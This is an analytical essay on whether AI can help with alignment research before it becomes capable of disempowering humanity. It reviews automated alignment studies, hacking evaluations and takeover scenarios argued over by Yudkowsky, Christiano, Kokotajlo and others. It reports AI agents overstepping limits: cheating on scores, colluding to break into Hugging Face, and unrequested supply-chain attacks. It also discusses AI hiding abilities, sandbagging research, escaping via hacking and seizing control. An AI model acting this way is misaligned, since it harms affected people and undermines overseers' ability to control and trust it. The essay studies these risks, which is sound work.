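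The agents succeeded more by searching than by inventing new methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed one published approach, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used the same family of training methods. When Chen and colleagues made agents submit only ideas that an AI judge rated as novel, results in open-ended conversations improved greatly for power seeking but worsened for sycophancy.

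Another of their experiments comes closer to the chain of successors that Leike had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some alignment training but not most of it. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for a dataset of about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

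The retraining may also have made the models worse in other ways. Chen and colleagues report that all ten winning models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These models still passed the check on general abilities because its samples were small and could only reliably reveal drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Some agents also cheated. The researchers caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, and most of these attempts involved retesting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

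A more basic limit is that people had already identified the ten failures and built tests for them. If nobody has noticed a failure, an agent has no test to optimise against, and if the failure only appears after days of work, the agent can't test hundreds of methods in two days. The models were also weak enough for people to recognise most bad answers. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

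### The same model on open questions

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to.

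For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They gave its paper on personas 2 points out of 6 and its other paper 1 point, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

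The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

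The agents made poor decisions when the early experiments went badly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it was looking for couldn't exist. AI reviewers rejected most of the drafts and named many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

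In Anthropic's study, a bad method got a low score and the agent tried another. Here the agents had to recognise for themselves that a line of research was failing and think of something better, which is a large part of what experimental science requires beyond improving a score.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But a second attempt at the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, whose AI research abilities Anthropic had deliberately limited. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

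### Which levels AI has reached

AI has reached U1 in more than routine coding. Even the rejected papers included literature reviews that impressed the human experts and a few findings that interested them. For example, one agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

AI has probably also reached U2 for work that can be scored reliably. Five agents can test about 150 methods in two days, which a handful of people could hardly do. But this is only one part of alignment research, and the parts that people still do limit the total gain. A tenfold overall gain would require AI to also take over a large share of the experimental science and conceptual thinking. People would still have to find new failures and build good tests for them.

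Neither study shows AI at U3, and the rejected papers suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 was well short of it. The window has therefore opened by Christiano's standard but not by Carlsmith's. It may be hard to tell when AI reaches U3 in conceptual work, because alignment researchers disagree about which of their colleagues' work is good.

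## How capable AI must be to endanger humanity

The window closes at D, when misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity. Humanity could be disempowered without going extinct. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano used the term "existential risk" for anything that could stop humanity from fulfilling a large part of its potential. People who survived under machines they couldn't overrule would have lost most of their future. He guessed that the possibility of misalignment makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation, and that a complete failure of alignment would make it close to 100 per cent worse.

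Most of the harm AI can do falls well short of endangering humanity. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions went down for days after an AI-powered hack. That is serious for people who rely on benefits, but the department can repair its computers and the government can change its policy on AI. Even a disaster that killed millions would be recoverable if the survivors could still decide what happens next.

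Human misuse is a separate danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes malicious people who use a model to attack computers from a model that takes harmful actions without a malicious user. Aligning an AI with its user's intentions would not stop it from helping a terrorist. Misuse could also cause an existential catastrophe, but D concerns AI that acts against everyone's wishes. The two dangers involve many of the same skills, so a test of how much an AI could help a criminal is also evidence of what a misaligned AI could do.

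### What determines D

D depends on the AI's access to equipment and people, as well as on human defences. An AI that can design a weapon still needs a laboratory, or people who will build the weapon for it.

| Circumstance | Lowers D | Raises D |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the world | AI runs networks, factories and weapons | AI works on isolated computers |
| Number and speed of copies | Anyone can run many fast copies cheaply | A few copies run where people can switch them off |
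| Human defences | Weak computer security, slow governments | Good monitoring, tested backups, people ready to act |

D depends on what a misaligned AI could do, so an aligned AI can pass D without hurting anyone. The AI's motives determine whether passing D leads to disaster, but it doesn't have to hate people to cause one. In a standard example that Christiano uses, the AI wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips, and the conflict starts when people try to turn it off.

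A simple calculation shows how much defences matter. Suppose an AI makes repeated attempts to seize some critical system. Each attempt has a chance s of success and a chance c that people notice and shut the AI down for good. Otherwise it tries again. Its chance of succeeding eventually is

P = s / (s + c)

If s and c are both 1 per cent, the AI succeeds half the time, even though almost every attempt achieves nothing. If better monitoring raises c to 9 per cent, the AI's chance of success falls to 10 per cent without any change in its ability. If people shut down every copy when they catch one, extra copies make the process faster but don't improve the odds. If people can only stop the copy they have caught, and each of a hundred copies has an independent 10 per cent chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

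D can also move while AI improves. Suppose, as in the earlier toy example, that AI capability is at 40 and rises by 10 points a year, and that D is at 80 today. If D moves by m points a year, AI reaches it after 40 / (10 − m) years.

| What happens to D | m | AI reaches D | Window after reaching U in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences improve faster than dependence on AI grows | +4 | Year 6.7 | 4.7 years |
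| The two cancel out | 0 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Dependence grows faster than defences improve | −6 | Year 2.5 | 6 months |

Slow progress can therefore hurt as well as help. If AI improved by only 2 points a year while D kept falling by 6, AI would become dangerous in year 5 and useful in year 10. D would probably fall more slowly than that, because people would have less reason to hand over work to AI that was barely improving. But they might take years to make full use of the AI they already had, and D could fall throughout that time.

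### One system, many systems, or a lost argument

Yudkowsky expects one system to cross D by itself. In a story he told in 2021, developers let an AI work on its own design. It becomes better at AI research, then broadly intelligent, and realises it should hide its abilities. It builds a secret version of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals chips to run experiments, and eventually reaches superintelligence. A system like that might use nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to kill everyone within seconds. Yudkowsky stressed that the story was one possibility among many and that his view didn't depend on its details.

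This AI would have to be far better than any person at several sciences and at planning in secret. But it would need very little access to the world at first, and no help from people who knew what it was doing. D would be high on a scale of ability, but ordinary defences could do little to raise it further.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. But he doesn't think the AI Yudkowsky describes would be the first dangerous one. Before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he expects other AIs either to have killed people in "more boring ways" or to have radically advanced human research. He also thinks an AI couldn't hide its abilities for long, because training rewards impressive work and so selects against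 systems that hold back. This argument is more convincing for skills that developers reward than for skills they don't measure, since an AI could do excellent chemistry for its developers and still hide how well it could plan an escape.

In Christiano's picture, AIs could endanger humanity without any one of them being a genius. He described a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AIs of roughly human ability, where the AIs do almost all the important thinking and, by default, run most of the militaries that matter. He compared this to having ten bad employees for every human being. People would struggle to take the work back because nothing else could do it as efficiently. By the time they were sure something was wrong, the AIs could stop them.

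By default, he expected that people wouldn't put up much of a fight and that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold accountable. If people did resist, he expected violent conflict. He also thinks an abrupt coup has a good chance of happening. Keeping AI out of weapons might not delay a coup much, since he expects less than a year between AI being used only in research and development and a world with killer robots everywhere.

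D is a lower level of ability in this picture, and it depends much more on decisions about deployment. A country could raise D by keeping people in charge of its weapons and power stations, but it might fall behind rivals that didn't.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, pays more attention to the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. He expects this to be a period rather than a single day. It could come when somebody deploys a misaligned AI, when the AI finishes training, or even years earlier. An AI could win without defeating an army by neutralising the people who might stop it, who in 2020 were a small group of researchers and bloggers. It would only have to persuade those in power that the method used to make it safe had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably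 already believe.

Rivalry between AIs might not protect humanity, just as rivalry between European empires did not stop them from conquering much of the world. Kokotajlo also describes dangers from AI that has no plans of its own. A company that dismisses the risk could use AI to win the public argument, or persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that society couldn't solve the problem.

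The ability required could be modest, but it is harder to explain why the loss would be permanent. A company that wrongly trusts its AI can change its mind after an accident, as long as no AI is strong enough to stop it from doing so. The mistake becomes irreversible only if stronger systems arrive before people correct it. If that happens, the point of no return comes before D, and alignment research has less time than the full length of the window.

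| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must be able to do | Far surpass people in science and secret planning | Do most work about as well as people | Win political arguments, perhaps on somebody's behalf |
| What else it needs | Very little | Huge numbers of copies throughout the economy and armed forces | Powerful people who are willing to believe it |
| What people notice beforehand | Perhaps nothing | AI transforming the world | An ordinary-looking policy dispute |

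### Cyber ability

Nobody can safely test whether an AI could take over the world, so researchers test individual skills. Computer hacking is especially relevant because a misaligned AI could use it to escape its developer's machines and gain access to more chips, on which it could run copies of itself.

AI has improved at cyberattacks very quickly. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model could do any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model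 failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and on expert assessments involving a hardened browser and operating system.

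In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular also found a large improvement. The model's success rate on hard challenges was 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI described its findings as a lower bound, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'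 UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

However, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, and it had automated protection but no human team watching for intruders. In terms of the formula above, AISI measured s with c close to zero. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

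The centre also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach similar ability during 2027. Nobody can switch off every copy of such a model, so its spread would lower D. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, which would raise D.

Success in hacking tests is weak evidence that an AI could permanently disempower humanity, because the tests end when the AI breaks in. To disempower humanity permanently, it would have to stay in control while people disconnected machines, cut off the electricity and restored their systems from backups. It would also have to keep power stations and chip factories running.

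### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts that model above CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model.

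The newer Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that graders estimated expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered, much like the agents that struggled with open-ended AI research. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed the threshold.

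Both thresholds measure how much a model helps people, so they are mainly about misuse. A misaligned AI would still need someone to do the laboratory work, whether or not they knew what it was for. A weapon that killed most people would also kill those who maintain the AI's computers, so an AI that wanted to stay in power would first need robots or loyal survivors. Kokotajlo points out that an AI might not care about surviving, or might threaten a catastrophe as blackmail.

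### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

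The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. People regained control, but a system trying to entrench itself would have had a week after the attack to do so. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

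OpenAI later built a simulation of the same situation, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, points to independent tests in which Astra went beyond its authorised scope. The Next Web reported in September that, in AISI's simulations, an early version of Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count completed attacks, so the increase may partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. Even so, good behaviour in OpenAI's simulation didn't carry over to AISI's.

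Other organisations had similar problems, and several paused some of their testing afterwards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that four AI models broke into real systems during tests for Anthropic, after an outside partner's error left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found no evidence that these models had worked with other agents, tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

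These incidents show that agents sometimes cross clear boundaries to complete a task, and that hundreds of them can do so together. They don't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or meant to keep it. But even without such motives, a much more capable AI might take control of important systems because doing so helped with its task. It might then resist people who tried to take them back before it had finished.

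### Anthropic's misalignment rating

After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably can't do much in secret, that known misalignment is unlikely to cause much harm, and that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed. It also argues that existing safeguards would probably limit the damage if something went wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

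Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk is low.

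The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. This suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic's models haven't reached D, because a model above D could also pose low risk if it were well aligned. The rating covers only the models Anthropic assessed, so it gives no estimate of how much more capable a model would have to be to reach D.

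## Which threshold comes first

An AI that can do the whole research job (U3) can also multiply researchers' output (U2) and assist them with smaller tasks (U1), so AI reaches these levels in the order U1, U2, U3. D could fall anywhere among them.

| Order | What it means for the plan |
|---|---|
| D, U1, U2, U3 | AI becomes dangerous before it helps at all |
| U1, D, U2, U3 | People with AI assistants have to align the first dangerous systems largely by themselves |
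| U1, U2, D, U3 | AI multiplies what human researchers can do, but any AI that could replace them could also take over |
| U1, U2, U3, D | AI can do the whole research job at a time when people could still recover if it turned out to be misaligned |

AI has already reached U1 with no clear sign that it has passed D, so the order in the top row is probably wrong. We can't be certain, because a model above D would look harmless if it was aligned or was waiting to act.

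The plan would be easiest to carry out if D came last. But if D falls between U2 and U3, people can still use AI to speed up their research, as long as they manage to align the first system capable of taking over before relying on it.

### Whether good research requires dangerous ability

Christiano expects AI to help with alignment in small ways well before it can double the pace of AI research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he adds that by the time it can do that, it will probably also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself extremely fast before it makes superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment. He considers this mostly unjustified and expects AI to get better at improving itself only gradually.

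Christiano also expects early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that involve many people at first. If he is right, useful research may not require an AI that can plan and carry out a whole project by itself, an ability that a takeover would need.

We can't tell from the small ways AI already helps how much more it can help before it reaches D. He also concedes that faster research doesn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would.

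In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different argument in a written debate with Yudkowsky. He thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. For example, he thought an AI could learn to prove theorems far better than any human without any goals about the outside world. Evolution shaped human brains for activities like taking over a tribe, and hardly at all for doing science. Ngo inferred that an AI with Einstein's ability at science should be significantly easier to build than one with the same level of ability at taking over the world.

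Yudkowsky compared building an AI that proves theorems very well but can't manipulate humans to building one that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Driving a red car has so much in common with driving a blue one that training a system to do the first also teaches it the second. He thought people who don't know what proving theorems has in common with manipulating humans will overestimate how far they can push the first ability without getting the second.

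He allowed one exception. Suppose aliens promised to give humanity an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A shallow system that had memorised a vast number of patterns from other proofs might find one. But he didn't think helping with alignment was much like this.

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Ngo's write-up of his views with comments from others, made the disagreement more specific. Ngo expected AI to surpass people at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science while still falling well short of the generality people had thought necessary. Yudkowsky was comfortable with the idea that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, another famous unsolved problem, before the world ended, but not with the idea that it might design nanomachinery before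 then. He called these different orders of problem, and said it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery could lead to an act that saved the world.

AI's later success at the Mathematical Olympiad doesn't settle the argument, since both men's views allowed for it. However, Ngo had hoped for less goal-directed systems, and companies now sell agents that work towards a goal for hours or days. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to learn how a test was scored. Ngo had expected most of the danger to come from AI that learns by open-ended trial and error. He thought such AI was a long way off, because feedback on long tasks in the real world is slow. Yudkowsky doubted that a shortage of suitable training environments would slow developers much.

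Limiting an AI to answering questions rather than acting may not help either. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that only makes plans becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its output to a motor. He also asked which restricted set of questions an AI could answer that would save the world without making the AI dangerously general.

Even Yudkowsky accepted that general AI can exist below D, though he doubted that it could do enough there to matter. He said that a general AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only in fields like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and that he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

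### What the help would consist of

Ngo suggested that AI could save the world by making progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this is even more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. He argued that anyone who could get an AI to do that safely should have it do something easier first. In November 2021 he compared asking for weak, safe systems that do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". On this view, an AI that does better alignment research than people is dangerous because the work requires a powerful system, however narrow that system appears.

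AI agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, so writing AI code is not in itself a sign that a system has reached D. Yudkowsky's claim must be about the quality of the work. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested a clearer wording: AI that helps enough to make a real difference is almost certainly already dangerous. The dispute is then about how much help makes a real difference.

Yudkowsky suspected that optimists avoid this question by keeping their descriptions vague. They can imagine an AI that designs nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, and one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He challenged Shah to describe a safe, narrow AI that helps with alignment research, and Shah offered several examples. An AI could experiment on a neural network and give its parts names that people understand. It could rewrite the network as a readable computer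 program. It could search for inputs that make another AI misbehave, which developers could use for testing or further training.

In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished between several things that "AI helping with alignment" could mean.

| What the AI does | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|
| Hands people a textbook from the future on how to build a robust superintelligence | Powerful enough, but the AI kills you |
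| Helps with literature reviews | Safe, but too weak |
| Helps people translate the inside of a neural network into ordinary language | Always part of the plan, but not enough |

Shah said he meant the last of these. Yudkowsky thought that seeing more clearly inside AI systems would give people stronger evidence that the systems were planning to kill them, but no way to stop the systems from planning it. Shah pointed out that his search for bad inputs was a way to change a system as well as inspect it. But he concluded that they had not found the real source of their disagreement. They differed over how hard it is to align neural networks at all, and that difficulty would determine whether such help was enough.

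Work like Shah's last example now exists. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study found training methods that reduced all ten of the failures they worked on, and nobody has suggested that they were close to taking over the world. This is good evidence that AI can do some real alignment work below D, but much weaker evidence that such work is enough. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the experiment, says that the team did not test whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Companies use that kind of training to make models more capable, so nobody knows whether these gains would last as models approach D.

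Shah also argued that a measure can be valuable without solving alignment, because many partial measures raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI becomes lethal. For example, if an AI only states plans and people carry them out, a plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that those people don't notice where it leads. Shah thought such measures had a reasonable chance of being enough until AI could do the work that ended the danger.

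Yudkowsky answered that the plan itself is dangerous, because people could cause a catastrophe by following any plan powerful enough to save the world. He argued that an AI whose plans are too weak to have such large consequences is useless. This reasoning leaves out plans that people could never have thought of but can understand once they see them. Shah's measure would help with those plans. It would not help if people carried out plans they didn't understand, and companies that let agents act on their own don't use it.

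### Whether people can check the work

The argument that useful AI comes first is stronger if people can check what the AI produces. They can then use research from a system they don't fully trust, even if it is bad at judging its own mistakes. Christiano says checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, in claiming that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment.

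Yudkowsky's example is an AI that sends megabytes of instructions to tiny machines, which follow them to place trillions of atoms. No human could check what those instructions would do. Alignment research need not be so hard to check, since an AI can write it as papers and code for human readers. But Christiano's experience also comes mostly from fields where researchers are not trying to mislead the people who check their results.

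Even an honest AI could cause trouble, because its research may contain errors that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so researchers have to measure something they hope is closely related.

The difficulty grows if each AI helps to align the next. According to Bowkis and colleagues, people then have to judge both whether the next system is safe and whether they will be able to assess its research well enough to judge the one after that. If each judgement had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 77 per cent for five judgements and 60 per cent for ten.

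Christiano's rule is most convincing for work where a score or an experiment can reveal mistakes, and least convincing for conceptual work. It therefore supports the claim that U2 comes before D much better than the claim that U3 comes before D.

### Uneven skills

So far the argument has treated AI ability as a single quantity, but an AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another. It could become skilled at hacking or persuasion before it becomes skilled at research. In an extreme version of this worry, AI becomes wildly superhuman at persuasion, and might be able to take over the world, before it is as good as a person at alignment research.

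If an AI plans to take over by building a stronger successor, it must first be good enough at alignment to make sure the successor shares its goals. This is a reason to expect U3 before D, but only for takeovers that depend on a stronger AI.

A toy example shows how the order of the thresholds can depend on a single skill. Suppose AI masters hacking in year 1, persuasion in year 3, conceptual research in year 5, long-term secret planning in year 6, and running industry without people in year 9. It could take over through machines, which requires hacking, planning and running industry, or through people, which requires persuasion and planning. A route opens once AI has every skill that route requires, and AI reaches D when the first route opens. U3 depends only on conceptual research, except where noted in the table.

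| Case | AI reaches U3 | AI reaches D |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| AI masters secret planning in year 4 | Year 5 | Year 4 |
| Conceptual research also needs the planning skill | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| People block the route through persuasion | Year 5 | Year 9 |

Ngo's view resembles the top row, because he thinks research needs less of what makes AI dangerous. Yudkowsky's resembles the third row, because he thinks research and takeover rely on the same underlying ability. The bottom row illustrates Shah's point about partial measures.

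In 2026, AI was better at hacking than at open-ended research. Claude Mythos Preview passed most of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, while reviewers rejected both AI-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The tests involved different models and are hard to compare, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that a hacking attempt either works or doesn't, so an AI can practise millions of times and learn from each result. AI has done well for the same reason at alignment work with a clear score.

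Persuasion could also improve this way, because a company can count how many people change their minds. Secret planning over several years is much harder to practise. If a takeover mainly requires skills with quick feedback, D could easily come before U3, since conceptual alignment research has almost no quick feedback. This is less of a concern for U2, because AI could reach much of it through work that people can score.

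An AI might also be able to do alignment research but deliberately do it badly. Christiano's argument that training selects against AIs that hold back is weak here, because developers have few good examples of conceptual alignment research to train on. AI could then reach U3 before D and still not help people with alignment.

### Rogero and Greenblatt

The MIRI researcher Joe Rogero turned the doubts about motives into a general argument in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025). The essay responds to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, who imagined AIs that outdo the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital research. Greenblatt thinks the first AIs to reach this level need not be wildly superhuman, unless some necessary skill lags so far behind that all the others are far above human level by the time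 it is good enough.

Rogero considers even the minimum level extreme. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that these abilities alone would be enough to take over the world, since AIs are fast and can run as many copies of themselves. He is over 90 per cent confident that any AI smart enough to solve alignment will be smart enough to wonder why it should solve it.

He argues that because instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities, an AI that asked a person about every one would never get anything done. A useful AI therefore has to understand competing aims and settle the conflicts itself. It could probably do the same with its own aims. It would also spend the equivalent of many years thinking about what drives AIs and the consequences. If its aims differed from its developers' aims, it would very likely find out.

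This is a good argument that such an AI would understand its own motives. It doesn't show that those motives would be bad, and Greenblatt immediately asked about that. Rogero answered that the plan assumes misalignment, because anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need that AI to solve alignment. But people might be able to align an AI that is slightly better than human experts and still need its help to align one that is far beyond them. Rogero also argued that developers can train an AI to be competent but not to be good. Greenblatt sees this as much more open. He has put the chance that AIs at this level would scheme at about 40 per cent if developers made no special effort to prevent it.

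Rogero also argues that if there is a range of capability in which AI can solve alignment but not defeat humanity, it must be narrow. He quotes a colleague who adds that the AI must also be unable to design a successor that could defeat humanity. This condition lowers D a long way, because an AI that can automate AI research may be able to design such a successor long before it could win a conflict itself. Rogero expects the leading companies to go straight through any such range as they compete for more capable systems. This prediction is about how long AI stays between the thresholds, so it could come true even if U3 came before D.

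The essay's series, *Against Muddling Through*, ends by predicting that people will not get docile, brilliant AIs before they solve alignment. Elsewhere in the series, Rogero puts the chance that any cognitive power sufficient to solve alignment is also sufficient to defeat humanity at about 70 per cent. His estimate leaves about a 30 per cent chance that AI could solve alignment before it became able to take over. His confidence in the overall conclusion rests more on his views about motives and companies than on the order of the thresholds.

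An AI between the thresholds could also fail to help. One reader mentioned *AI 2027*, in which a system called Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't work against its developers. Rogero replied that Agent-3 tries to align its successor, Agent-4, but fails for much the same reasons as the human staff. It can't tell success from failure well enough, and the people in charge are unwilling to give up performance for safety.

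Greenblatt and Rogero both doubt that people can safely hand all safety work over to AIs before D. Greenblatt says AIs given all that work would be able to take over "almost by definition", since they would be in charge of keeping AI safe. If they were seriously misaligned, humanity would be more or less lost, which isn't true of the weaker systems before them. He and Rogero disagree about whether people can align the first U3 systems with the help of weaker AI.

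### Aligning the first AI that people hand over to

Conitzer describes fully automated alignment research as close to a contradiction in terms, because building the final automated researcher is the last alignment work that people do. If they then step back completely, that system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. The only exception he suggests is an AI that faithfully simulates humans as it works, which would arguably be a way to get more human input. He doubts that people can build the final researcher well without a good understanding of the scenarios that worry them.

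Greenblatt's plan has the same structure, but he thinks the last piece is manageable. AI below U3 would let people put far more thought into aligning the first U3 systems. Those systems would have to pursue their developers' aims reliably when doing safety research, including on open-ended, hard-to-check tasks, and keep doing so as they learned more about themselves. They would not have to share human values completely. Some researchers also expect useful work from AI whose aims are in doubt.

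Rogero uses "alignment" to mean something much more demanding. He would call an AI aligned if a superintelligence acting on the AI's considered values would steer the world much as one acting on humanity's would. He suspects that anyone who could align a weak AI this thoroughly would understand minds well enough to align a superintelligence too, so he doesn't think weaker systems give people an easier version of the problem to start with. He expects people to have done about 0.1 per cent of the work needed to align a superintelligence by the time AI can take over all safety work.

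Separating the two definitions removes some of their disagreement. Greenblatt can accept that full agreement with human values is out of reach and still hope for an AI that does honest research. Rogero would reply that an AI with even slightly different aims could get more of what it wants by seizing power. But an AI that reliably does what its developers ask would not seize power for that reason. Whether developers can make such an AI is still an open question.

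They also disagree about whether partial alignment makes AI any safer. Rogero thinks it provides almost no safety until alignment is very nearly solved. If an AI's goals conflict with ours, he argues, the outcome depends on whether it is smart enough to notice the conflict and win, and making it 10 or 15 per cent friendlier changes only what it does after it wins. He compares training against misbehaviour to fitting stronger lids on a drum while the pressure inside keeps rising.

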